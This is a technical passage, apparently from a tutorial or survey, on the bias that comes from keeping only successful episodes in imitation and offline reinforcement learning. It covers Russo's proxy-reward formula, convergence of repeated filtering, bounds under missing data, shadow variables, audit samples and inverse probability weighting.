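Many tasks have graded returns, and a curator has to decide what counts as success. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Russo's guarantee carries over when the curator keeps each episode with probability equal to its return. In practice, curators more often keep the episodes above a threshold. Russo treats the threshold as a proxy reward and compares the two improvements in the true objective:

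$$\frac{\text{gain with proxy}}{\text{gain with true reward}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}(s)}{\mathcal{I}(s)}}\times\mathrm{Corr}_{a\sim\pi_0}\big(A(s,a),\tilde A(s,a)\big),$$

where the tildes mark quantities computed with the proxy. A threshold can help by separating the actions more sharply, but if the correlation is negative, the policy gets worse.

His illustration has 100 arms. The best arm gives returns that average 0.9 and cluster near that value. The other 99 average 0.5, with most returns close to 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.8 keeps about 92% of the best arm's episodes and about 30% of a typical other arm's, so the filter favours the best arm. A threshold of 0.99 keeps about 1.5% of the best arm's episodes and about 6% of a typical other arm's, so imitating the kept episodes moves the policy away from the best arm.

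This also explains the gambling task, where a policy conditioned on a reward of 1 averaged −0.17. The behaviour policy received a reward of exactly 1 in about half of its episodes, and the imitating policy did so in about five sixths. The imitating policy did better on the proxy, which ignored the size of the losses.

### Repeating the filter

A developer can collect new attempts with $\pi_+$, filter them and imitate again. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that under mild conditions, repeating this process makes the policy's value converge to that of the best policy using only actions that the original one sometimes took. An earlier analysis of reward-weighted regression, which makes the same update, had shown convergence under somewhat different assumptions. On the two routes, the success rate rises from 0.60 to 0.75, 0.84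 and 0.88 in three rounds. On Russo's two arms, the policy needs about 230 rounds to pull the better arm 99% of the time.

For single-step problems, the number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of that best policy grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For longer discounted problems, Brun and Sun's upper bound grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^p$, where $p$ depends on the problem and can be very large. Standard value-based planning needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds for these longer problems and one round for single-step problems. These results assume exact updates. Every round also needs new attempts with outcome labels, so a fixed file of successes allows only one round.

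### Improving a policy and finding the best one

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, set a higher standard than Russo and asked when a return-conditioned policy is close to the best possible. They require three conditions:

- The behaviour policy achieves the requested return with probability at least $\alpha$ from every starting state.
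- The environment is nearly deterministic, so that each step departs from its usual outcome with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- The requested return falls by the amount of reward already received. With a single reward at the end of the episode, this means asking for 1 until the end.

The policy then falls short of the requested return by at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha+2)H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps. The bound is zero in a deterministic environment, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show by example that even a little randomness can matter.

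In one example, the behaviour policy rarely takes the better of two actions. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the better action succeeds 90% of the time and the worse one 10%, and the policy takes the better one in 10% of episodes. Successes with each action then make up 9% of all episodes, so the imitating policy picks the two equally often. As Russo's theorem predicts, it improves on the behaviour policy, raising the success rate from 18% to 50%, but the best policy would reach 90%.

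Even in a deterministic environment, imitating the best episodes can take an enormous amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with $H$ steps in which only episodes with a total reward above $H/2$ reveal the better first action. The behaviour policy takes the rewarded action one time in ten, so fewer than one in $10^{H/2}$ episodes qualifies, which for 20 steps is fewer than one in ten billion. A method that learns values from single transitions avoids this problem because it needs only a few examples of each transition.

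Value-based methods can also stitch episodes together. Suppose a robot opens a drawer but then drops the mug, and in another episode it starts with the drawer open and puts the mug inside. From these two episodes, a value-based method can learn to open the drawer and then put the mug inside. A success filter would prevent this by deleting the first episode, which shows how to open the drawer.

In the experiments, value-based methods beat return-conditioned ones on most datasets, most clearly on maze tasks that need stitching. One return-conditioned method did best on a pen-manipulation task with only 25 human demonstrations. All these methods had the complete data. The value-based methods would have lost much of their advantage on a dataset filtered for successes, where the transitions themselves are biased.

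### Good policies from wrong rewards

If the data are good enough, a policy may not need correct rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by training about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms on 15 locomotion datasets and 15 robot-manipulation tasks. They replaced the true rewards in standard offline datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1, then measured the resulting policies with the true objective.

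The table gives some results for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm. Expert policies score around 100. Hopper is a one-legged robot that must move forward without falling, and HalfCheetah is the simulated running task.

| Source of data | Plain imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mid-level policy | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, many policies | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
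| HalfCheetah, mid-level and expert | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, expert only | 93 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 93 |

On the first dataset, all three wrong rewards produced better policies than the true one. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism, which keeps an agent close to the data. Hopper's recordings end when it falls, so the agent must stay upright to stay within the data for long. The original policy lasted 457 steps on average, while the agent trained on zero rewards lasted almost all of the possible 1,000. HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, so an agent can stay within the data whether it runs well or badly, and it needs the reward to tell the two apart.

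Li and colleagues call this property of a dataset positive data bias. Take a class of possible rewards, right or wrong. For each one, consider the policies that maximise it without ever leaving the states and actions in the data. The dataset is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if all of these policies come within $\epsilon$ of the best true return. (The full definition also allows for policies that meet these requirements only approximately.) In practice, they estimate the bias as

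$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}},$$

where $J^*$ is the estimated best return and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on wrong rewards. If 100 is the best score, the first dataset in the table comes out at about 12 and the third at 1.7. Data from an optimal policy has infinite bias, because staying within the data then means acting optimally.

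These results support removing bad behaviour from the data, which Li and colleagues tested directly on 16 simulated navigation tasks with safety costs. They deleted every transition that incurred a cost and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised safety algorithm for each task, trained on the full data. They used only three random seeds and describe these results as preliminary.

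However, the researchers tuned each agent's degree of pessimism by measuring its true performance, so they still had to know what counted as success. The result also depends on the algorithm. When trained on data from a mid-level policy for a two-legged walker, conservative Q-learning scored 81 with true rewards and 2 with zero rewards.

Removing failures seriously harmed some algorithms even when the rewards were correct. In their wrong-reward runs on Hopper and the walker, Li and colleagues had removed the transitions in which the robot falls. To check the effect of this removal, they also trained on the reduced data with the true rewards. On expert Hopper data, ATAC's score stayed at 111, but implicit Q-learning fell from 110 to 24 and Conservative Q-learning from 101 to 1. Li and colleagues suggest that training became unstable without the signal that an episode had ended.

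Their theory also assumes that the recorded transitions follow the true dynamics. Keeping only successful runs breaks this assumption when outcomes depend on luck, so staying within the data does not steer the robot away from the fast route.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, independently found that many offline algorithms do well with zero or constant rewards on common benchmarks, but performance dropped sharply on a maze task with randomly generated goals.

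### A better policy and a wrong score from the same file

If the robot tried each route 1,000 times, the filtered file holds 300 fast successes and 900 safe ones. Imitation uses the ratio of these counts, which reflects how reliable each route is. A value function loses this information, because the success rate among kept attempts is 1 on both routes.

The policy's action probabilities can't substitute for values, because they also depend on how often the robot tried each route. If it had taken the fast route in 900 of 1,000 attempts, the file would contain 270 fast successes and 90 safe ones. The imitating policy would then take the fast route 75% of the time. Its success rate would still rise from 36% to 45%, but anyone who read its action probabilities as values would wrongly conclude that the fast route was better.

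A developer who only trains a policy to imitate the kept episodes may never need a correct score. The error matters once the score is used to choose actions or train a policy. For example, a robot that picks the route with the higher value, estimated from successes alone, takes the fast route every time and succeeds in 30% of attempts, half its original rate. Reinforcement learning against a learned reward carries a similar risk and can also produce high-scoring behaviour that the training data never covered.

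The error also matters when the score is used to judge new behaviour, for example when a success classifier trained only on successes selects the attempts for the next round of imitation. If the classifier labels every attempt a success, nothing is filtered out and the policy stops improving. If it accepts failures from bad actions more readily than successes from good ones, the correlation in Russo's formula becomes negative and the policy gets worse, which correct labels are guaranteed to prevent.

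Researchers often test a reward model by training an offline policy on the learned rewards and measuring how well it performs. This test may miss such errors, because a policy trained on expert data may perform well whatever the rewards are. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) therefore reports two reference policies for every task, one trained on the true rewards and one trained with every reward set to zero. If the two perform equally well, researchers cannot use that dataset to tell whether a learned reward is any good.

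## What must be known before the bias can be undone

The robot that tried each route 1,000 times left a filtered file with 900 safe successes and 300 fast ones. A robot with quite different odds could have left the same file if it had taken the safe route 1,500 times and the fast route 500 times, and succeeded 60% of the time on each.

| World | Route | Attempts | Success rate | Successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
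| One | Safe | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| One | Fast | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Two | Safe | 1,500 | 60% | 900 |
| Two | Fast | 500 | 60% | 300 |

The safe route is three times as reliable as the fast one in World One and equally reliable in World Two. The overall success rate is 60% in both worlds, so a user who learns that the 1,200 successes came from 2,000 attempts still cannot tell which world produced them. The success rates of the two routes are not identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions would not determine them uniquely even if the file were infinitely large. A better network or a longer training run therefore can't help.

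### Inverting the filter

The worlds differ in how often the robot tried each route, that is, in the behaviour policy $\pi_0$. Solving Russo's formula for the policy that imitates successes for the success rate gives

$$Q(a)=\frac{P(a\mid\text{success})\times P(\text{success})}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

In World One this is $0.75\times0.6/0.5=0.9$ for the safe route and $0.25\times0.6/0.5=0.3$ for the fast one. In World Two it is $0.75\times0.6/0.75=0.6$ and $0.25\times0.6/0.25=0.6$.

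For a task with many states, the same formula becomes $Q(s,a)=V(s)\,\pi_+(a\mid s)/\pi_0(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_+$ is again the policy that imitates the successes. $V(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when comparing them. Someone who knows the behaviour policy $\pi_0$ can therefore rank the actions in a state without knowing how many attempts failed. In World One the ratio $\pi_+/\pi_0$ is 1.5 for the safe route and 0.5 for the fast one, so the safe route is three times as likely to succeed, whatever the overall success rate. Since the safe route's success rate can't exceed 1, the fast route can succeed at most a third of the time.

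The overall success rate is much less useful without the behaviour policy. If 60% of attempts succeeded, safe successes make up 45% of all attempts and fast successes 15%, so the robot took the safe route in 45% to 85% of attempts. The safe route's success rate could be between 0.53 and 1, and the fast route's between 0.27 and 1.

The formula also identifies actions that always fail. Suppose the behaviour policy grasps mugs by the rim in a tenth of its attempts, but a large file of successes contains no rim grasps. The formula then gives rim grasps a success rate of 0. For a grasp that the policy never tried, the formula gives $0/0$, so the success rate remains unknown.

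Language-model developers are in the best position to use this, because they can compute the probability that the original model gave to every token. For a partial solution $s$ to a problem $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{V(s)}{V(x)}=\frac{P(s\mid x,\text{success})}{P(s\mid x)}.$$

The model's choice of tokens is the only source of randomness in the text, so the original model gives the denominator, the probability of the text. A model fine-tuned on the successes approximates the numerator, the probability of the same text among successes. If the original model solves a problem 20% of the time, and the fine-tuned model is three times as likely to write a certain opening, that opening leads to a correct answer 60% of the time. This calculation is theoretical, and small errors can ruin it. A consistent error of 1% per token grows to a factor of about 145 over 500 tokens.

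The formula also requires that the filter remove only failures. If operators also delete clumsy successes, the formula gives the probability that an action led to a kept episode, which is lower than the probability that the action worked.

### Explanations that fit equally well

A censored sample, which still lists every attempt, has a similar ambiguity. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attempts have labels (540 successes and 60 failures) and the other 400 are blank. Labelling may have been unrelated to the outcome, with each attempt having a 60% chance of getting a label, in which case the robot succeeds 90% of the time. Or every success may have been labelled but only 13% of failures, in which case the robot succeeds 54% of the time. Both accounts predict the same counts, so the counts can't show whether selection is ignorable, as in the first account, or nonignorable, as in the second.

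Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that such a twin always exists. They split any nonignorable model fitted to incomplete data into two parts. The first describes the observed values and which values are missing. The second describes the missing values themselves, and it comes entirely from the model's assumptions rather than the data. They keep the first part and replace the second with what ignorable selection requires, which is that missing values follow the same distribution as observed ones with the same recorded history. The new model therefore fits the data equally well and differs only in its predictions for the missing values. In the example, one account predicts that 90% of the blanks are successes and the other predicts 0%.

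Statisticians run tests of whether selection is ignorable or nonignorable. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test assumes its nonignorable model is correct, and they can check that model only against the observed values. Charles Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, likewise calls the assumption that outcomes are missing at random non-refutable.

Knowing the filtering rule can be enough to undo the bias. If a strict success filter removed only the labels of failures, every unlabeled example is a failure, and the user can label it zero. Correction is harder when the filter let some failures through, when people chose what to label, or when someone deleted the failures from the dataset entirely.

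### Worst-case bounds

Even if the missing outcomes could be anything, the data still limit the average. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed that known limits on an outcome imply limits on its mean. For a reward between 0 and 1, and with $D=1$ for kept cases as before,

$$P(D=1)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid D=1]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[Y]\;\le\;P(D=1)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid D=1]+P(D=0).$$

Setting every missing reward to 0 gives the lower bound on the true mean reward, and setting them all to 1 gives the upper bound. If a curator kept 60% of episodes and their mean reward is 0.9, those episodes contribute $0.6\times0.9=0.54$ to the true mean. The missing 40% contribute between 0 and 0.4, so the true mean lies between 0.54 and $0.54+0.4=0.94$.

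Knowing something about the filter narrows this range. If the curator dropped only episodes with rewards below 0.5, the missing 40% can add at most $0.4\times0.5=0.2$, so the true mean is at most 0.74. The complete-case estimate of 0.9, which ignores the missing episodes, must then be too high. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the filter removes only failures, every missing reward is 0 and the true mean equals the lower end of the range.

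The width of the interval is the missing share multiplied by the range of the reward. On a scale from 1 to 5, as in *RoboReward*, losing 40% of the scores leaves an interval 1.6 points wide. Collecting ten times as many episodes through the same filter leaves it just as wide, because the uncertainty comes from the missing scores, not from sampling. Small samples also make the two ends of the interval uncertain. In *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, Imbens and Manski show how to allow for this. Their confidence interval is narrower than one built to cover the whole original interval, since the true mean cannot be near both ends at once. With 1,000 pass-or-fail attempts, theirs would run from about 0.51 to 0.95.

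Computing these bounds requires knowing the total number of attempts. In a truncated sample, the share of missing episodes is unknown, so recorded episodes averaging 0.9 are compatible with a true mean anywhere between 0 and 1.

Conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Worst-case bounds assume almost nothing. Each approach below assumes more to get a narrower answer, which makes that answer less credible.

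### Known keeping rates and positivity

Suppose a curator keeps every success and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the failures, whatever the state. If $k$ is the success rate among kept episodes that pass through a state, the true odds of success are

$$\frac{V(s)}{1-V(s)}=\varepsilon\,\frac{k}{1-k}.$$

In state A, the robot succeeds 30% of the time, but its success rate appeared to be 0.81 when the dataset kept one failure in ten. That rate corresponds to odds of about 4.3. Multiplying those odds by 0.1, the fraction of failures kept, gives odds of 0.43, which correspond to the true success rate of 0.30. The correction uses only the kept episodes, so it also works on a truncated sample.

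The analyst must know what fraction of failures the curator kept. If the curator kept 5% but the analyst assumes 10%, the estimate for state A comes out at 0.46. The fraction must also be the same in every state, or known for each one. A single fraction would be wrong if an operator deletes recordings of dropped mugs at once but often keeps recordings of near misses.

*Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) sets out the cases that Zadrozny distinguished when she formalised selection bias for machine learning. When selection depends only on recorded features, it is ignorable. When it depends only on the outcome, it changes the proportion of each outcome, which the odds formula corrects. When it depends on both, an analyst needs additional features, recorded for every case, that account for the selection.

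With a strict success filter, $\varepsilon=0$ and $k=1$ in every state, so the formula multiplies zero by infinity. The filter violates positivity, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of inclusion. Methods that reweight the kept data need this condition because they let each kept case stand for similar missing ones, and a strict filter keeps no failures to stand for the missing ones. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026), which studies logs with missing rewards, states the condition formally by requiring the chance of observing the reward to lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every state, action and reward.

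Knowing the number of attempts can partly make up for the missing failures. If a developer samples 16 solutions to each problem and keeps the 4 correct ones for a given problem, the model's success rate on that problem is $4/16$, which can be calculated without the 12 deleted solutions. This gives only the value of the starting state. Calculating the values of later states requires either the number of attempts that reached each one or the behaviour policy. An overall failure rate for the whole dataset is even less informative, because it determines only the average and, as the two worlds show, can leave the ranking of actions completely undetermined.

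### Selection instruments

A selection instrument is a variable that affects whether a case is included but not its outcome. Suppose a laboratory randomly assigns half of its robot's attempts to a day shift and half to a night shift, and the night shift has too few people to score everything. The day shift scores 80% of its attempts, with a mean reward of 0.87. The night shift scores 40%, with a mean of 0.96.

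If the shift has no effect on the robot, random assignment makes the true average the same on both shifts, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.96 must come from selection. The people scoring apparently favour good attempts, especially when they are short of time. Comparing the shifts therefore provides evidence of nonignorable selection that the scores alone could not.

Assuming that both shifts have the same true mean also narrows the bounds on it. On the day shift, the unscored 20% could have any reward, so the true mean lies between 0.70 and 0.90. The night shift's scores allow 0.38 to 0.98. The shared mean must lie in both intervals, so it is between 0.70 and 0.90. Ignoring the shifts would give wider bounds of 0.54 to 0.94. If the two intervals did not overlap, the assumption would have to be false.

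Even with an instrument, the answer is still an interval. Manski notes that observing an instrument does not identify anything by itself, and the economist David Lee (2008) notes in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* that a single instrument with two values does not give a unique answer without further assumptions. To get a unique answer, one value of the instrument would have to bring inclusion close to 100%, or the analyst would have to model how selection works, as Heckman's method does.

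The usual difficulty is finding a credible instrument. Lee wanted to know whether a job training programme had raised wages, which can be observed only for people with jobs. His data had many variables that predicted employment, including education, race, gender and criminal record, but all of them could plausibly affect wages too. In a robotics laboratory, a busy day may change which episodes people save, but it may also make the operators hasty.

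### Shadow variables

A shadow variable must meet nearly the opposite conditions. It must help predict the outcome but be unrelated to inclusion after accounting for the outcome and the other recorded variables.

Return to the 1,000 attempts with 540 labelled successes, 60 labelled failures and 400 blanks. Suppose a simple program checks the last camera frame of every attempt for a mug in the sink. It finds one in 80% of the labelled successes and 20% of the labelled failures, so it is not very accurate. Among the blanks it finds one in 35%. If it is right equally often on labelled and unlabelled attempts with the same outcome, the share $q$ of successes among the blanks must satisfy

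$$0.8\,q+0.2\,(1-q)=0.35,$$

so $q=0.25$. The blanks contain 100 successes, and the robot's true success rate is 64%. Nobody had to assume that the blanks resemble the labelled attempts. The program's errors do no harm either, because the labelled attempts show how frequent they are.

The calculation fails if the program's output influenced the labelling, for instance because operators saw it on a screen and scored only the attempts it had marked as successes. It also fails if the program finds a mug equally often after successes and failures, since every value of $q$ then fits the data. It is impossible if the filter removed every failure, because the program's error rate on failures can only be estimated from labelled failures.

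The shadow variable must also satisfy completeness, which means it must distinguish the possible outcomes well enough to determine how common each one is among the missing cases. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) notes that a two-valued shadow variable is enough for a two-valued outcome, but that a continuous outcome needs a continuous shadow variable and additional conditions. If the outcome is a score with five possible values, a yes-or-no verdict used as the shadow variable gives fewer equations than unknowns. Wei and colleagues use the state that follows a reward as the shadow variable. When states and rewards take finitely many values, completeness requires that, for each state and action, the matrix of next-state probabilities given each reward have as many linearly independent columns as there are reward levels.

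Offline logs usually contain the next state, so using it requires no extra data collection. This works only if the next state does not affect whether someone records the reward, and it is not an option after dropout, when the next state is missing too. Wang and colleagues, who study dropout in hospital records, instead use an earlier measurement, the patient's previous consciousness score.

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, drop the completeness requirement and accept an interval for the average rating instead of a single estimate. Their "weak" shadow variables come from a language model that reads the record of an unrated case, such as a customer-service chat transcript, and judges how well the service went. The authors search over all the inclusion probabilities that would reproduce both the observed ratings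 and the model's judgements, and report the lowest and highest average ratings these allow. The interval ranges from the full worst-case bounds when the judgements are uninformative to a single point when they are fully informative. In partly simulated experiments with real dialogues, the intervals were about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds, and their midpoints had about 41% less error than estimates from classical methods for nonignorable missing data.

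The same study recommends prompting the language model to judge matters such as whether the answer was correct or the task was finished. Telling it about the customer's history or personality may improve its predictions, but those details can also affect who leaves a rating, which would violate the exclusion assumption. The study used customer service ratings, but a developer whose users rate only some of a chatbot's answers has data of much the same form.

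### Assuming a distribution

An analyst can also assume the mathematical form of the distribution that the missing cases came from. This is the only method here that works on a truncated sample without outside facts, but errors in the assumption can be impossible to detect.

Suppose a developer samples four solutions to each problem and keeps only the correct ones, so problems with no correct solution are missing from the file. If all the problems are equally hard, with success rate $p$, the number of correct solutions per problem follows a binomial distribution. A problem has exactly one correct solution with probability $4p(1-p)^3$ and exactly two with probability $6p^2(1-p)^2$. If the file contains equal numbers of these two kinds of problem, $p$ is 0.4, and $0.6^4$, or about 13%, of the original problems are missing.

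If we add an equal number of problems that the model can never solve, the file stays the same, but the true success rate is now 0.2 and 56% of the problems are missing from it. The binomial formula fits the file perfectly in both cases.

Even a correct parametric form doesn't always give a unique answer. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that nonignorable dropout can remain unidentifiable when both the dropout probabilities and the distribution of rewards and next states have fully parametric forms.

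The table summarises what each route offers for the three degrees of loss.

| Route | Censored (outcomes missing) | Dropout (record stops early) | Truncated (episodes deleted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | The full list of attempts reveals it | The record reveals it up to the break | Ranks actions within a state, if someone kept the policy |
| Keeping rates | Recover success rates if some failures have labels | Need a rate for each step | Recover success rates if some failures remain |
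| Selection instrument | Narrows the bounds | Narrows the bounds step by step | Also needs attempt counts for each value of the instrument |
| Shadow variable | Identifies the mean if complete, otherwise narrows the bounds | Must predate the break | Needs a log of the variable for deleted episodes |
| Assumed distribution | Gives an answer if the form is right | Gives an answer if the form is right | Gives an answer, with no deleted cases to check it against |

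### Trimming bounds for comparisons

Worst-case bounds become very wide in comparisons of two policies, because the analyst has to set the best case for one against the worst case for the other. Lee found this in his evaluation of Job Corps, a large US training programme for disadvantaged young people. The government had randomly assigned applicants to the programme or a control group, but four years later more than 40% had no job and therefore no wage. Bounds of the kind Horowitz and Manski developed for experiments put the effect on wages between −75% and +80%.

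Lee's alternative adds one assumption, monotonicity, which means that the treatment pushes inclusion in one direction only. Suppose 200 people try a chatbot, half assigned at random to version A and half to version B. Fifty users of A leave ratings, with a mean of 0.70. Sixty users of B leave ratings, of which twenty are 1.0, thirty are 0.8 and ten are 0.2, for a mean of 0.77. Monotonicity here means that anyone who would rate A would also rate B.

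B's sixty raters then consist of fifty who would have rated either version and ten whom B prompted to respond. Nobody can tell which ten, but they make up a known share,

$$p=\frac{0.6-0.5}{0.6}=\frac16.$$

If those ten people gave the lowest ratings, removing their ratings raises B's mean to 0.88. If they gave the highest, removing them lowers it to 0.72. So B is better by 0.02 to 0.18 for people who would rate either version. For all users, the worst-case bounds on the average difference are −0.39 and 0.51.

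For Job Corps, the trimmed interval 90 weeks after assignment was 4.2% to 4.3%, even though wages were missing for about 54% of people. The interval was narrow because nearly equal shares of the two groups had jobs, so there was almost nothing to trim. At the end of four years, after allowing for sampling error, Lee could rule out effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%.

Monotonicity can't be tested in general, and it may well be false for ratings. Someone who leaves ratings only to complain might rate A and stay silent about a better B. Lee's bounds also cover only the people who would respond either way. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (Samii, Wang and Zhou, 2025) narrows the bounds by using many recorded characteristics of each case. *Horowitz-Manski-Lee Bounds with Multilayered Sample Selection* deals with treatments that also change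 which group a case falls into, such as easy or hard tasks. Lee's bounds mix the effect within each group with the effect of moving cases between groups.

Trimming does not help when the data are filtered by the reward itself. If only successes are kept, every kept outcome is 1 for both policies, so the trimmed difference is always zero. Trimming could still help compare something else about the successes, such as how long they took, if one policy completes every task the other does. A robot that sometimes drops things by chance will not meet this condition exactly.

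### Audit samples

A small random sample that bypasses the filter can replace most of these assumptions. Take the censored example again, with a kept share of 60%, a mean reward of 0.9 and worst-case bounds of 0.54 to 0.94. Suppose someone picks 50 of the 400 blank attempts at random, watches the videos and scores them, and the average is 0.3. The estimate of the true mean is

$$0.54+0.4\times0.3=0.66,$$

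with a margin of error of no more than about 0.06 either way. Fifty labels have cut an interval 0.40 wide to one about 0.11 wide. They also settle whether labelling was related to the outcome, which the original 600 labels could not do.

An audit works because the analyst controls the selection. Every blank attempt had the same one-in-eight chance of being chosen, so positivity holds and inclusion in the audit does not depend on the reward. Choosing the clearest videos, or the ones at the top of the folder, would lose both guarantees. If the auditor cannot score 5 of the 50, worst-case bounds still apply to that tenth of the missing attempts, but add only $0.4\times0.1=0.04$ to the width.

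A truncated sample has no records of the omitted attempts to audit, so the developer has to run new attempts and keep every one. If the policy, tasks and hardware are the same as before, 100 new attempts give estimates of the overall success rate and of how often the policy takes each action, the two quantities the inversion formula needs. For a robot that people control by hand, this may be the only way to learn how often operators try each grasp. The new attempts also supply some failures, though perhaps too few to train a success classifier. A type of failure that occurs in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 new ones.

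### Sensitivity analysis

When no audit is possible, an analyst can ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. The simplest version is to assume that missing episodes score $\delta$ lower on average than kept ones. If 40% of episodes are missing and the kept ones average 0.9, the true mean is $0.9-0.4\,\delta$. A developer who needs a mean of at least 0.7 therefore has it unless the missing episodes average below 0.4. Somebody who knows the laboratory may be able to judge whether that is likely, even if they could not say what the average is.

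Chen and colleagues do the same for shadow variables. Exclusion requires that the odds of a missing rating do not vary with the shadow variable among cases with the same outcome and covariates. They let those odds vary by up to a chosen factor and recompute the interval, which can only grow as the factor does. In the example of the program that looks for a mug in the sink, exact exclusion gave a success rate of 0.64. If the odds can differ by a factor of 1.25 in either direction, the rate lies between 0.61 and 0.67, and with a factor of 1.5, between 0.58 and 0.69.

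In the two-route example, the behaviour policy is uncertain. Three quarters of the successful attempts were on the safe route, so that route is more reliable as long as the robot chose it in fewer than 75% of all its attempts. Anyone who is sure that the robot split its attempts roughly evenly can rank the routes correctly without knowing the exact split.

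## Weighting kept data and filling in missing rewards

Suppose a robot succeeds in 600 of 1,000 attempts, and a curator keeps all the successes and one failure in five. The dataset then holds 600 successes and 80 failures, so its success rate is 88%. An analyst can correct for the missing failures by counting each kept failure five times, which brings the failure count back to 400 and the success rate back to 60%.

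This method is called inverse probability weighting, because each kept case gets a weight of one divided by its inclusion probability. Here the weight is 1 for a success and 5 for a failure. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, trace the method back to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. If $p_i$ is the inclusion probability of attempt $i$, the estimated mean reward is

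$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i D_i\,Y_i/p_i}{\sum_i D_i/p_i}.$$

Each failed attempt has a one-in-five chance of entering the file and counts five times if it does, so on average it counts once. The denominator estimates the original number of attempts, so the formula also works on a truncated sample whose original size is unknown. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the formula gives the same answer as correcting the odds with a known keeping rate, but a developer can also apply the weights to a training loss. A success classifier trained on the 680 episodes, with each failure's loss multiplied by 5, learns from the original mix of outcomes.

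Weights can also correct the estimated dynamics. Closing the gripper on a mug gave a firm grip half the time, and the robot then succeeded in 80% of cases from a firm grip and 20% from a loose one. Out of 1,000 attempts, this filter would keep 420 with a firm grip and 180 with a loose one, so a firm grip would look 70% likely. Giving every transition its episode's weight returns both totals to 500. The weight has to come from the whole episode because the filter selected episodes by their final outcome.

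### Rare failures and large weights

The fewer failures the curator keeps, the more failures each kept one must represent. The table shows the 400 failures under stricter filters. The last two columns give the range within one standard deviation, and this variation comes entirely from chance in which failures the curator kept.

| Failures kept | Weight | Average number in the file | Failures they stand for | Estimated success rate |
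|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 5 | 80 | 360 to 440 | 58% to 63% |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 20 | 313 to 487 | 55% to 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 4 | 201 to 599 | 50% to 75% |

If the curator keeps one failure in 1,000, the estimate is useless. About two times in three, the file contains no failures, and the estimated success rate is 100%. Otherwise, it contains at least one failure with a weight of 1,000, and the estimate is 38% or lower. A strict success filter keeps no failures, which violates positivity. The weight would be one divided by zero, and there are no failures to apply it to.

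Analysts often limit large weights. Wang and colleagues, for example, set a floor of 0.01 on their estimated probabilities, so no weight can exceed 100. Limiting the weights makes estimates more stable but brings back some of the bias. If the curator kept one failure in 1,000 and the analyst capped the weight at 100, the kept failures would count as only 40 failures on average instead of 400, giving an estimated success rate of about 94%.

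A curator who cannot store every failure could therefore keep a random one in twenty and record the rate. Without a known rate, the analyst has to estimate the inclusion probabilities. This is fairly easy with a censored sample if inclusion depends only on recorded information, because a classifier can learn to predict which cases have outcomes. It is harder if inclusion depends on the missing outcome or something else unrecorded.

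### When recording stops part-way

Wang and colleagues derive weights for dropout. Their aim is off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the value of one policy, the target policy, from a log that another policy may have generated. In their model, recording may stop just after the action $A_t$. The reward $R_{t+1}$, the next state $S_{t+1}$ and everything later are then missing. The probability of stopping,

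$$\lambda(S_t,A_t,R_{t+1},S_{t+1}),$$

may depend on the reward and next state that go missing, but not on earlier events. An analyst who suspects that earlier events matter can add them to the state.

The simplest approach is to use only the complete transitions. Wang and colleagues prove that these complete-case estimates are consistent if dropout is ignorable, meaning that they converge on the true value as the data grow. If dropout is nonignorable, they can be biased. The proof uses the Bellman equation, according to which the error

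$$\delta_t=R_{t+1}-Q^{\pi}(S_t,A_t)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S_{t+1})$$

averages zero for each state and action when $Q^\pi$ and $V^\pi$ are the true values. If dropout depends only on the state and action, the surviving transitions are a fair sample of what follows that action, and their errors still average zero. If it depends on the reward or next state, they generally don't.

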